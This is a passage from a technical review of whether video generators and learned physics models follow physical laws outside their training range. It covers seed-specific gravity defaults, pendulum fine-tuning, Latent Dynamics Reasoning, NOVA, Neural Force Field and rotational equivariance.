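With one seed, CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 for all five requested values from 5 to 15, with differences of only a few hundredths. With another seed, it produced about 7.1 each time. Requests outside that range gave the same two values. The fits were good, so the falls were smooth but at the wrong rate.

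Averaging over the two seeds would give a gravity of 9.25 for every request. At a request of 9.8, the average would be 6% too low, although gravity was 16% too high in one video and 28% too low in the other. Fitting the reversion formula to these averages gives α = 0 and g₀ = 9.25, so the model would seem to revert to roughly Earth's gravity, although neither video shows it.

Looking at all the clips without regard to their seeds would not reveal the pattern either. The values would scatter around 9.25, as they would if the model produced random gravities. Both formulas depend only on the requested value, so they cannot explain differences between seeds and would fail in either case. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore calculate a seed index,

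SDI = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1)W),

where n is the average number of usable clips per seed, B measures the variation between seeds and W the variation within them. (B is n times the variance of the seed averages if every seed has n clips, and W is the average variance among clips with the same seed.) An index near 1 means that the seed accounts for almost all the variation, and an index near 0 that it accounts for almost none. For the two seeds above, with five clips each, B is about 46 and W about 0.02, so the index is 0.998.

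The index is meaningful only if every seed is run with every requested value. In a simulation where the seeds varied along with the requests, a generator that ignored the requests had a slope of 1.006 and so looked almost perfectly faithful.

### Which pairs of model and parameter show it

Only 8 of the 18 model-parameter pairs had enough usable clips at unfamiliar values to test the two formulas, and both formulas failed for all 8.

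| Model | Parameter | Usable clips at unfamiliar values | Seed index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | Gravity | 7 | 0.995 |
| LTX-Video | Bounciness | 4 | 0.985 |
| LTX-Video | Friction | 4 | 0.511 |
| CogVideoX | Gravity | 12 | 0.919 |
| CogVideoX | Bounciness | 9 | 0.997 |
| DynamiCrafter | Gravity | 17 | 0.343 |
| DynamiCrafter | Bounciness | 6 | 0.997 |
| DynamiCrafter | Friction | 20 | 0.176 |

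The index measures the seed's share of the variation, so it can be high even when the variation is tiny, though Khanbayov and Kurban count all five pairs with an index above 0.9 as clear cases of seed-specific defaults. In the bouncing-ball clips from CogVideoX, the ratio of the ball's speed after a bounce to its speed before was always between 0.97 and 1.00. For DynamiCrafter it was between 0.99 and 1.00, apart from one clip with an impossible value above 1. Both models therefore had nearly the same default for every seed, a ball that loses almost no speed. The gravity results for CogVideoX are better evidence that changing the seed can change the physics a lot.

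The pairs with a low index are harder to classify. On the friction test, one DynamiCrafter seed gave a coefficient of about 1.8 for every request. Another gave about 4.7 for familiar values and 7.6 for unfamiliar ones, although the unfamiliar values included one much lower than the familiar range. The second seed's output changed with the request but did not follow the requested values.

The rejection of clamping is also less general than it sounds, because the formula with min(g, g_edge) has no lower edge. Complete clamping would turn gravity requests of 1.6 and 3 into 5, and requests of 20 and 25 into 15. The published code also puts the edge by default at the lowest unfamiliar value, which would be 1.6 for gravity. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that this choice is crude. It hardly matters for CogVideoX and gravity, where each of the two seeds gave the same value at high and low requests.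 A formula with two edges might have fitted the pairs with a low seed index better.

In the published procedure, the seed sets both the random noise with which generation starts and the starting state of the drawn scene. The different gravities could therefore come from differences in the first frame instead of the noise. Running several noise seeds from the same first frame would separate the two effects.

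### How far the result reaches

In ten of the 18 pairs, no clip at familiar values was usable, mainly because the clips were too short to show an oscillation. DynamiCrafter's 16 frames did not cover a full period in most of the pendulum and spring tests. All three models are also fairly old, and the bare drawings look very different from ordinary video. Thozhiyoor and colleagues obtained usable clips of falling objects from other models with more realistic scenes.

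A text request for gravity is also ambiguous, because the drawing does not show how many metres wide the scene is. A model that assumes a different scale could produce the wrong number without violating the law, but it should still make objects fall faster on Jupiter than on the Moon. The rank correlation between requested and measured gravity was −0.27 for LTX-Video and 0.05 for CogVideoX, so neither model got even the order right. Another test gave DynamiCrafter the first and middle frames of a fall instead of text, and every usable clip had a gravity close to zero.

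Khanbayov and Kurban firmly established the absence of a response only for LTX-Video and gravity, where they could show that the slope was within 0.2 of zero. That model mostly left the disk near its starting position, so this result is little evidence of how well it simulates falling. For CogVideoX and gravity, the slope was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.31, which is far from the correct slope of 1 but compatible with a weak response.

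The training videos are unknown, so the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar values is a guess, and nobody can check whether 11.4 and 7.1 resemble particular training cases. Almost all ordinary footage shows Earth's gravity, so a request for 5 or 15 may have been about as unfamiliar as one for 20, though slow-motion footage would add lower apparent values.

Khanbayov and Kurban also had a vision-language model rate the physical plausibility of 630 clips from 1 to 5. The ratings had almost no correlation with how well the motion fitted the law. The model gave a 5 to one clip that collapsed into visual noise and a 1 to a cleanly tracked fall. The ratings came from one model with one prompt, so they are weak evidence about such ratings in general.

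### The pull of common rules

A model could also revert to the rule that was most common in training. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with scenes in which a ball hits a movable pillar. A demonstration video shows how bouncy the objects are and how their masses compare, which their appearance does not reveal. The model then receives half a second of a new scene, before any collision, and predicts the next five seconds. The researchers simulate each scene's future under both the demonstrated rule and a common rule, so they can see which future a wrong prediction resembles.

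Rare rules always make up 5% of the training samples here, and common rules are one, four or 16 times as frequent. In a published example with a rare rule, the trajectory model MaNGO predicted motion after the collision that was closer to the common rule than to the demonstrated one.

This evidence does not carry over easily to pretrained video generators. Xiao and colleagues also tested Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B and Wan2.2-TI2V-5B without fine-tuning. In two-dimensional scenes, their average position errors were 0.44 and 0.47 metres, compared with 0.18 for MaNGO and 0.09 for the researchers' own method. But the generators had not trained on the benchmark's rules, so how often each rule appears in the benchmark cannot explain their errors. In the published example, Cosmos got the collision response wrong, which is different from favouring the common rule.

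Some preference for common rules is reasonable when a demonstration is unclear. Xiao and colleagues' own method makes the trade-off explicit. It chooses a rare rule over a common one only if the rare rule explains the demonstration better by more than

τ·log(n_common/n_rare),

where n counts training exposures and τ sets the strength of the preference. At a ratio of 16 to 1 and τ = 1, the threshold is 2.8. At τ = 0 frequency has no influence, and the choice rests on how well each rule fits the demonstration and how far the fit has to move from a rule learned in training.

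In *InfiniteWorld*, Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026) found a similar preference in models that answer questions about videos instead of generating them. They simulated scenes with ordinary physics and scenes with changes such as upward gravity, unusual friction or a sideways force. They asked each of the 15,229 questions without video, with the frames in order, and with the frames shuffled. In one task, the models had to name the altered factor or say that the physics was normal.

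Qwen3.8-27B did much better on normal scenes than on altered ones. Giving it the frames improved its accuracy on altered scenes, but its most common answer for them was still "normal". This held when Zhang and colleagues moved that option to another position in the list, so the preference was for the answer's content rather than its position.

Other models used the video more. Over all tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.7% without frames, 55.9% with frames in order and 43.8% with shuffled frames. The lower score with shuffled frames indicates that its answers depended partly on the motion. The model was good at recognising that two videos had the same altered physics, but poor at noticing when the same factor had changed by a different amount. A model can thus recognise that gravity is unusual without tracking its value, which is what the gravity requests to video generators tested.

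### Lamps that follow the pendulum law

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence of a response that follows physical laws. They fine-tuned six pretrained video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling, using only the models' usual loss, with no term for the laws of motion. Before fine-tuning, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

A real pendulum swings more slowly as its swings get wider. If T₀ is the period for very small swings and θ₀ the largest angle in radians, the period is

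T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16).

With the smaller terms that this formula omits, the period grows by 7.1% between swings of 10° and 60°, from 2.01 to 2.15 seconds for a one-metre pendulum. This effect contributed little to the training signal. The nonlinear part of the motion made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement, and 1% of the two-second training windows contained swings beyond 45°.

Li and colleagues released the lamp from various angles with the ceiling still. Given two seconds of a true swing, five of the six models lengthened the period for wide swings. Their median lengthening was between 60% and 132% of the correct amount. The models might have copied the period from those two seconds, so the researchers replaced the footage with an artificial swing whose period did not depend on its width. The effect weakened only slightly, so it came mostly from how the models continued the motion.

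When the models received only one frame, only Wan still lengthened the period, and it did so with three of four seeds. HunyuanVideo-1.5 left a lamp released at 60° hanging in mid-air. Every training video had started with the lamp at rest in its normal position, so a still lamp at a wide angle was new. The same model generated a correct swing when given two seconds of motion, so it may have failed with one frame because it inferred the starting state incorrectly, not because it hadn't learned the law.

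The tests with new lengths can reveal edge clamping. The lamps' equivalent length, which sets their period, ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 metres in training and from 0.70 to 1.76 metres in the test. At 1.76 metres, the correct period for small swings is 2.66 seconds, but a model that clamped at 1.51 metres would give 2.47 seconds. Li and colleagues calculated the length that would produce each generated swing. For Wan, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and Helios, this length was outside the training range on the correct side in every test at the two extremes. Wan's median error at these extremes was at most 6.3%, although the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away.

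Pretraining seems to have helped outside the training data. Two smaller models, trained from scratch on the same lamp videos, had about half of Wan's error on the validation cases and also learned the effect of swing width when given two seconds of motion. But their fitted lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When a scene had three lamps, the smaller models merged the lamps into one in the centre, as in every training video, while the pretrained models kept all three. This differs from Kang and colleagues' experiment with moving balls, where a fine-tuned pretrained model did worse outside the training range than one trained from scratch.

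The extension is modest and came after fine-tuning on thousands of correct simulations, which Khanbayov and Kurban did not give their models. Brief events were also difficult. In a further test, a block rocking on the floor lost only 31% as much rotation speed at each impact as it should have.

The fine-tuned lamp models did not follow stated numbers either. They received the lamp's length both as a number and in an image, but the two always agreed in training. When the researchers switched a lamp's stated length from short to long, which should have changed the period by 17%, Wan's generated period changed by only about 0.3%. Wan took the length from the picture. The strength of gravity is not visible in a still picture, and all the lamp videos used the same value, so it is still unknown whether these models could learn to follow a request for a different gravity.

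## Models with integration, forces or symmetry built in

The fine-tuned lamp models had to learn the pendulum law from thousands of videos. A modeller can instead build part of a law into the network before training, as Lemos and colleagues did with their graph network for planetary orbits. Latent Dynamics Reasoning (LDR), which Li, Liu and colleagues presented in August 2026, does this for video. It receives only pixels, like the diffusion models of Kang and colleagues, but it calculates motion with a fixed formula, and its network learns only a correction to that formula.

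### Three frames and a formula

An LDR model receives the first three frames of a video and generates the next 29. A convolutional network turns each frame into several feature maps, each showing how strongly one learned feature responds at each point in the frame. The model then calculates the centre and spread of the response in each map. Li and colleagues call the resulting list the structured latent. It records where things are and how large, but very little about how they look.

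If s(t) is the latent for frame t, subtracting neighbouring frames gives velocities, and subtracting the velocities gives an acceleration:

v(0) = s(1) − s(0), v(1) = s(2) − s(1), a(0) = v(1) − v(0).

From t = 3 onwards, the model works out each new frame in three steps:

a(t−2) = a(t−3) + f(v(t−3), s(t−3))

v(t−1) = v(t−2) + a(t−2)

s(t) = s(t−1) + v(t−1)

The only network in the update step is f, which supplies the change in acceleration from one frame to the next (the third-order residual). The rest of the step is numerical integration, which here is plain addition. The model draws each new frame by moving the pixels of the last opening frame to match the new latent. The encoder, f and the decoder train together from random weights.

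When f is zero, the three steps reduce to

s(t+1) = 3s(t) − 3s(t−1) + s(t−2).

The formula predicts the next position by taking three times the latest position, subtracting three times the one before it, and adding the one before that. Positions of 0, 1 and 4 give 12 − 3 + 0 = 9, and the next step gives 16. The formula continues the square numbers because their third difference is zero. It moves a ball at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on to 0.3, and one at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on to 1.8. The formula has no training range, so it applies at any speed. It is also exact for a falling ball, whatever the strength of gravity, because the acceleration is constant.

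Uniform motion and free fall therefore need no learned residual, so the model only has to locate the ball and keep f near zero. Because the correct value of f is zero at every speed, even a network that extrapolates linearly can predict it correctly outside the training range.

Locating the ball accurately enough is hard because repeated addition magnifies small errors. Suppose the frame shows the whole ten-unit world at 256 pixels per side, and the model misplaces the ball by 0.001 units, about a fortieth of a pixel, in the second frame. If f is zero, the error grows to 0.9 units by the last frame. The measured errors are far smaller, so either training must have made the latent change very smoothly from frame to frame, or f must cancel part of the error.

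### Errors on five tasks

Li and colleagues tested LDR in PhyWorld, the simulator of Kang and colleagues. Training speeds ranged from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.4. Tests outside this range used speeds as low as 0.05 and as high as 6, with radii from 0.6 to 2. They added two tasks to uniform motion, parabolic motion and collisions. In bouncing, a ball rebounds from the ground and loses energy each time. In looming, a moving ball steadily grows or shrinks.

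The diffusion baseline is DiT-S, the smallest of the earlier video models. In the version without dynamics, a network directly predicts the change from one latent to the next. The table gives position errors inside and outside the training range, with a separate model for each task.

| Task | Diffusion, inside | Diffusion, outside | No dynamics, inside | No dynamics, outside | LDR, inside | LDR, outside |
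|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform motion | 0.081 | 0.705 | 0.066 | 0.297 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Parabolic motion | 0.076 | 0.459 | 0.134 | 0.191 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Looming | 0.067 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.109 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Bouncing | 0.064 | 0.243 | 0.093 | 0.439 | 0.057 | 0.075 |
| Collision, whole video | 0.057 | 0.191 | 0.126 | 0.327 | 0.051 | 0.078 |
| Collision, after impact | 0.070 | 0.333 | 0.176 | 0.521 | 0.063 | 0.104 |

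Averaged over the five tasks, the gap between the two errors was 0.300 for the diffusion model and 0.013 for LDR, about 24 times smaller. When a single model learned all five tasks, LDR's gap was about 28 times smaller than the diffusion model's.

These averages include three tasks that the formula can solve without a residual. Looming is one of them, because the ball also moves and grows at a steady rate. LDR's gap is about 200 times smaller than the baseline's for uniform motion, ten times smaller for bouncing and five times smaller for collisions. The bouncing and collision tasks give better evidence of what the network learned.

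The ratio of two gaps also becomes large when the second gap is close to zero. LDR still has a clear advantage outside the training range, where the diffusion model's average error is 6.5 times LDR's. At the lower resolution of 128 pixels, LDR's gap was 20 times smaller with separate models but only five times smaller with a joint one. All results come from single training runs, so it is unknown how much they would vary with the random seed.

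LDR is also much smaller and faster than the baseline. It has 4.1 million weights instead of 106 million, and generates a clip in 0.04 seconds instead of 5.2. Most of the baseline's weights probably belong to the fixed network that compresses the videos, because DiT-S itself has only 22.5 million.

Coordinates alone do not explain LDR's results, because the version without dynamics also uses them and had an average error of 0.273 outside the range. As a joint model, this version failed even inside the range, with looming errors of 0.909 inside and 0.828 outside, which counts as a gap of zero. In the uniform-motion task, it moved balls downwards as if they were falling. Another version kept the integration but replaced the coordinates with the baseline's compressed images. Its average error rose from 0.062 inside the range to 0.151 outside, so integration helped even without the coordinates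 but worked better with them.

Li and colleagues say in one passage that the baseline fails by returning to the training mean, and in another that it returns to the closest training example. They cite Xu and colleagues for both, but Xu and colleagues found straight-line continuations. Average position errors cannot show which of the three the baseline did.

### Why impacts are harder

Suppose a ball moves one unit per frame, hits a wall and returns at the same speed. Its velocity changes from 1 to −1, so its acceleration is −2 for one frame and then zero. The network f therefore has to change the acceleration by −2 at the impact and by +2 one frame later. If it changes it by −1.9 and then +2, an acceleration of 0.1 remains. Unless f corrects this later, the ball slows down, stops nine frames after the impact and heads back towards the wall.

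For a ball twice as fast, the two corrections have to be −4 and +4. The residual depends on speed, so f has to extrapolate like any other network when a ball is faster than any in training. Because f ends in a tanh function, its output is also bounded. In a collision between two balls, the correct residual depends on both speeds and both masses.

LDR's errors follow this pattern. The error outside the training range was only 0.002 higher than inside for uniform motion, which the formula supplies, but 0.041 higher for motion after collisions, which the network has to learn.

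### A blue square moving left

Li and colleagues also trained LDR only on red balls moving from left to right, then gave it a blue square moving from right to left. LDR continued the motion correctly, while the diffusion baseline failed. LDR also handled a picture of Pikachu and a ball that looked like the Earth. Kang and colleagues' diffusion models, by contrast, turned squares into balls and sometimes reversed a slow ball's direction.

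Much of this transfer follows from LDR's design. The formula takes the direction of motion from the opening frames, so positions of 10, 9 and 8 give 7. The decoder moves the object's own pixels, so the square tends to stay blue and square. The harder part was locating a blue square with features the network had learned from red balls. The paper shows examples of this but gives no success rates.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the structured latent may miss processes that change only an object's appearance, such as its colour, and that simple coordinates may be too crude for richer scenes. They tested the model only on simple objects in a simulator.

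### Was it the first?

Li and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, LDR is the first video world model to extrapolate learned dynamics beyond its training distribution. Three months earlier, Nzoyem and Comi (2026), in *Render, Don't Decode*, had reported results outside the training range on PhyWorld's collisions. Their model is called NOVA. (A neural solver for heat transfer, fluid flow and similar problems, published in January 2026, has the same name but is unrelated.)

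The video model NOVA represents each frame by the weights of a tiny network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. For PhyWorld, this takes 987 weights. To move from one frame to the next, NOVA computes

z(t+1) = A(z(t)) + B(u(t)),

where z holds the weights, u is a list of four numbers that describes the motion, and A and B are networks. During training, another network infers u from two neighbouring frames. When NOVA generates a video, a recurrent network predicts u from the frames so far.

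Nzoyem and Comi trained NOVA on about 26,000 collisions and gave it the first three frames of each test. With the frame's width as 1, its position error rose almost fivefold, from 0.026 inside the training range to 0.125 outside. One passage of the paper describes the measure as a squared error, in which case the typical distance from the true position only about doubled. The error in total momentum rose from 0.055 to 0.40. A variant that did not separate appearance from motion did somewhat better outside the range, with a position error of 0.097.

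The NOVA paper shows the model closely following four collisions outside the training range and suggests that NOVA had captured the underlying dynamics. But its conclusion lists generalization outside the training distribution as a remaining challenge. The paper therefore claimed this kind of success before the LDR paper did, though NOVA's errors grew much more. On LDR's own collision test, LDR's error rose by about half outside the range, while the diffusion baseline's more than tripled. LDR's claim to be first is reasonable only if extrapolation means keeping the error close to its level inside the range.

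NOVA may do worse because it does not have to add up motion. In a test with moving digits, Nzoyem and Comi found that u represented a destination rather than a step from the current position. They suggest constraining the model with a rule such as z(t+1) = z(t) + Δt·u(t), the kind of addition LDR performs.

### Forces from a few trajectories

Integration can also start from forces. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Force Field*, built a model that learns the forces between objects and uses Newton's second law to turn them into motion. The force on an object q is

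F(q) = Σ_i W(f(z_i) ⊙ g(z_q)) + b,

where the sum runs over the objects that touch or attract q. The state of object i is z_i, f and g are networks, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and W and b convert the result into a force. Dividing by the object's mass gives its acceleration. A numerical solver then adds up the acceleration over small time steps to get the velocity, and adds up the velocity to get the position.

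The training data contain no forces, so Li, Shen and colleagues adjust the networks to reduce the difference between the calculated paths and the true ones. They cut long trajectories into short pieces so that the model learns local effects instead of whole paths.

Neural Force Field receives more information than LDR. Its input includes each object's position, velocity, angle and size, and sometimes its mass. Without the mass, the network has to predict force per unit of mass. The image version receives masks that outline the objects, whereas LDR first has to find the objects in the pixels.

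Li, Shen and colleagues tested the model on I-PHYRE, a set of puzzles in which a player removes blocks at the right moments so that balls fall into an abyss. They trained it on ten trajectories from each of ten games, then tested it on those games and on 30 new ones with different block lengths, ball sizes and arrangements. Some of the new games had several balls. They also simulated small comets around a massive planet, training the model on 200 trajectories with one or two comets over 50 time steps. The hardest test had seven or nine comets over 150 steps.

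The table gives the root-mean-square error of the predicted paths. Both comet tests ran for 150 steps.

| Model | I-PHYRE, familiar games | I-PHYRE, new games | One or two comets | Seven or nine comets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction Network | 0.124 | 0.194 | 0.752 | 6.942 |
| SlotFormer | 0.067 | 0.206 | 1.092 | 2.533 |
| SEGNO | 0.203 | 0.314 | 0.690 | 2.759 |
| Neural Force Field | 0.048 | 0.131 | 0.525 | 1.226 |

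The Interaction Network is an early graph network that predicts the next state directly, SlotFormer is a transformer, and SEGNO is a graph network with rotational symmetry and continuous-time integration. All of them received the objects' states instead of images. Neural Force Field had the lowest error in every column except the one for one or two comets over the original 50 steps, where its error was 0.097 and SEGNO's was 0.079.

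Neural Force Field was the best model, but it still got much worse in new situations. It had learned something useful about the forces, but not the exact law of gravitation. Its error was 2.7 times as high on new I-PHYRE games as on familiar ones, and it more than doubled when there were more comets. The correlation between its predicted and true comet paths fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

In an ablation, removing integration lowered the model's error on its comet training data from 0.080 to 0.044, so choosing by training error would have favored the version without it. But with seven or nine comets, that version's error was 3.518, almost three times the full model's.

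More precise integration was not always better, though the paper concludes that it was. A solver that adjusted its step size had the lowest error on new short trajectories (0.092), but with more comets its error was 1.788, higher than that of both fixed-step versions. Solving the equations more accurately cannot correct an error in the learned forces.

The researchers trained the image version on 12,000 trajectories from the original PHYRE puzzles, with 20 templates for training and five for testing. On the scale that rewards solving puzzles in few attempts, it scored 49.2 on the new templates. RPIN, an earlier model, scored 36.6 after training on 3.2 million trajectories. A separate pretrained network predicted from the force model's paths whether an attempt would succeed, so the score depends on both networks.

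The solver can also run backwards because it calculates positions and velocities explicitly. Li, Shen and colleagues ran it backwards from a final arrangement of comets to find starting conditions that would lead to it. In the larger systems, the squared error was 0.14, compared with more than 4 for the Interaction Network and SlotFormer, which had to search for starting conditions by repeatedly adjusting them.

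### More objects or new distances?

The comet test mostly measures combinatorial generalization. Adding a comet adds more pairs, and Neural Force Field sums their forces without passing the sum through another network. The Interaction Network passes its sum through a second network, and with nine comets instead of two, that sum can fall outside the range the second network was trained on. This may explain the Interaction Network's error of 6.942.

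The longer time span is also a weaker test of extrapolation than it seems. The force does not depend directly on time, so a model with the correct force can run for any number of steps. Small errors still build up, but running longer does not by itself require the model to predict a new kind of force.

Newton's second law does not determine how force depends on distance, so the modeller has to supply that law or the network has to learn it over the relevant distances. Suppose a network learns an attraction of 1/r² from pairs between 1 and 2 units apart and extrapolates in a straight line beyond that range. At r = 2, the force is 0.25 and falls by 0.25 per unit of distance, so the network would predict no force at r = 3 and a repulsion of 0.25 at r = 4, where the true force is an attraction of 0.0625. Even an exact solver using these predictions would calculate a path in which a planet flies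 away.

### From one direction to all directions

A modeller can also build in symmetry. A model is equivariant under rotation if rotating its input rotates its output by the same angle. If it predicts that a ball moving right at speed 3 will continue at 2.9, it must also predict 2.9 for a ball moving up at speed 3.

To see what this guarantees, let T be the true law, F the model and R any rotation. Suppose that T(Rx) = R·T(x), so the world has the symmetry, and F(Rx) = R·F(x), so the model has it too. Then

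‖F(Rx) − T(Rx)‖ = ‖R(F(x) − T(x))‖ = ‖F(x) − T(x)‖.

The last step holds because rotation does not change lengths. The model's error on a rotated case therefore equals its error on the original. If its predictions are correct for balls moving to the right, they are correct for balls moving in every direction, even if the training data contain only one direction.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) proves this for models that predict a compressed representation of the next state. The single-author note also reports small experiments run on a laptop. In one, models trained on a limited range of orientations learned to predict what happens when an agent pushes a T-shaped block in a simulator. The test data came from rotating held-out examples. The equivariant model's error was the same at every orientation. In the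 median of five runs, an ordinary network's error was about 13 times as high at its worst new orientation as at the familiar ones.

In a version with explicit coordinates, the ordinary network still predicted the agent's own nearly linear movement fairly well at new orientations. It failed on the block's rotation, where its error was larger than if it had predicted no change.

Wang points out that the proof guarantees the equivariant model's error is the same at every orientation, so measuring the error across orientations mainly checks the code. The error can still be high, and on one three-dimensional task it was about 43% of the squared error from predicting no change. Rotating the ordinary network's training examples is simpler and provides much of the same benefit. When the rotations came from the whole group, the ordinary network's error at new orientations was only 1.06 to 1.46 times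 its error at familiar ones.

Wang, Walters and Yu (2020) built different symmetries into convolutional networks and tested them on simulated convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below, and on real ocean currents and temperatures. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021, reports better accuracy and robustness when the test data differ from the training data by a symmetry transformation. The proof covers this kind of shift, and the data here are much more complex than a moving ball.

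### Why rotation does not help with speed

Suppose all training balls move to the right at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0. In a plot of horizontal against vertical velocity, their velocities form a short line. Rotational symmetry turns this line into a ring with an inner radius of 2.5 and an outer radius of 4.0. A ball at speed 1.0 is inside the hole, whichever way it moves, because rotation doesn't change speed.

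An equivariant model can still clamp perfectly. For example, a rule that raises every speed below 2.5 to 2.5 and keeps the direction is equivariant, because rotating the velocity before or after applying the rule gives the same result. This rule is wrong for every ball in the hole, although it is right for every ball in the ring. Equivariance doesn't prevent a model from clamping masses either, because rotating a ball doesn't change its mass.

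Another symmetry connects different speeds. The laws of motion are the same on a steadily moving train as on the ground, so adding one constant velocity to every object should add that velocity to the prediction. A model with this symmetry that is right for a lone ball moving at 3.0 is also right for one moving at 1.0. LDR's formula has this symmetry, since adding ct to the positions adds exactly c(t + 1) to the next position, for any constant c. But the network f receives the velocity, so LDR as a whole need not have the symmetry.

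Even this symmetry would not cover every collision. Two balls that approach each other at speeds of 3 and 2 have a closing speed of 5, and adding the same velocity to both doesn't change it. With training speeds of up to 4, closing speeds reach at most 8, but two faster balls can meet at 12. The symmetry also fails for a ball that bounces off the ground, unless the ground gets the same added velocity.

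### When the built-in structure is wrong

Whether a falling ball has rotational symmetry depends on whether the direction of gravity is treated as part of the system. *Equivariant Deep Dynamical Model for Motion Prediction* (2021) uses a swinging pendulum to explain rotation. Rotating the coordinate system changes the recorded positions but not the dynamics. This holds only if the direction of gravity rotates with the coordinates, because tilting a real pendulum while gravity still points down changes how it moves.

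A model can fail completely if its built-in symmetry doesn't account for the direction of gravity. Suppose it predicts a ball's change in velocity from its current velocity alone and is equivariant under all rotations. Rotating a velocity of zero leaves it unchanged, so the prediction for a ball at rest must also be unchanged by every rotation, and the only such prediction is zero. The model can never learn that a ball at rest will fall, however many falling balls are in its training data. It needs the direction of gravity as an input, or a weaker symmetry that covers only rotations around the vertical.

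LDR's formula handles sudden changes in the opening frames poorly. A ball that moves from 0 to 1, bounces and returns to 0 should be at −1 in the next frame. The formula gives −3 because it treats the bounce as a steady acceleration. The network f has to correct this error immediately, by an amount that depends on the ball's speed.

Air resistance causes a more gradual error. If drag slows a ball at a rate of c times its speed squared, its acceleration changes at a rate of 2c²v³, so the residual at speed 6 must be 3.4 times the residual at speed 4. If f learned the residual perfectly up to speed 4 and then continued in a straight line, its output at speed 6 would be only 2.5 times its output at speed 4. Li and colleagues did not test motion with drag, so LDR's small errors for uniform motion do not show how well it would extend a law that needs a learned residual throughout.

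Neural Force Field can fail when its inputs omit a relevant quantity. If two balls have the same size, mass and velocity but one is bouncier, the model receives identical inputs and must predict the same rebound for both. Li, Shen and colleagues expect that varying friction and elasticity could be difficult for a single model. They assumed rigid bodies and no randomness, and did not test fluids or soft objects.

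Built-in structure can help even when it is only roughly right. Wang gradually broke the rotational symmetry of a simulated world while leaving it in the model. The model's error at new orientations rose, but stayed below that of the ordinary network even when the symmetry was more than half broken. The experiment used one small simulation and compared the model only with a network trained without rotated examples. Wang and colleagues followed their work on exact symmetry with a 2022 paper on approximately equivariant networks, for systems whose symmetry is imperfect.

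A modeller can also learn the symmetry from the data. Wang tried this by searching for transformations that commute with a system's behaviour, then penalising a flexible network for violating them. In a small test, this removed 54% of the network's excess error at new orientations, about as much as supplying the correct symmetry by hand. The penalty doesn't enforce the symmetry exactly, so the remaining error can still vary with orientation.
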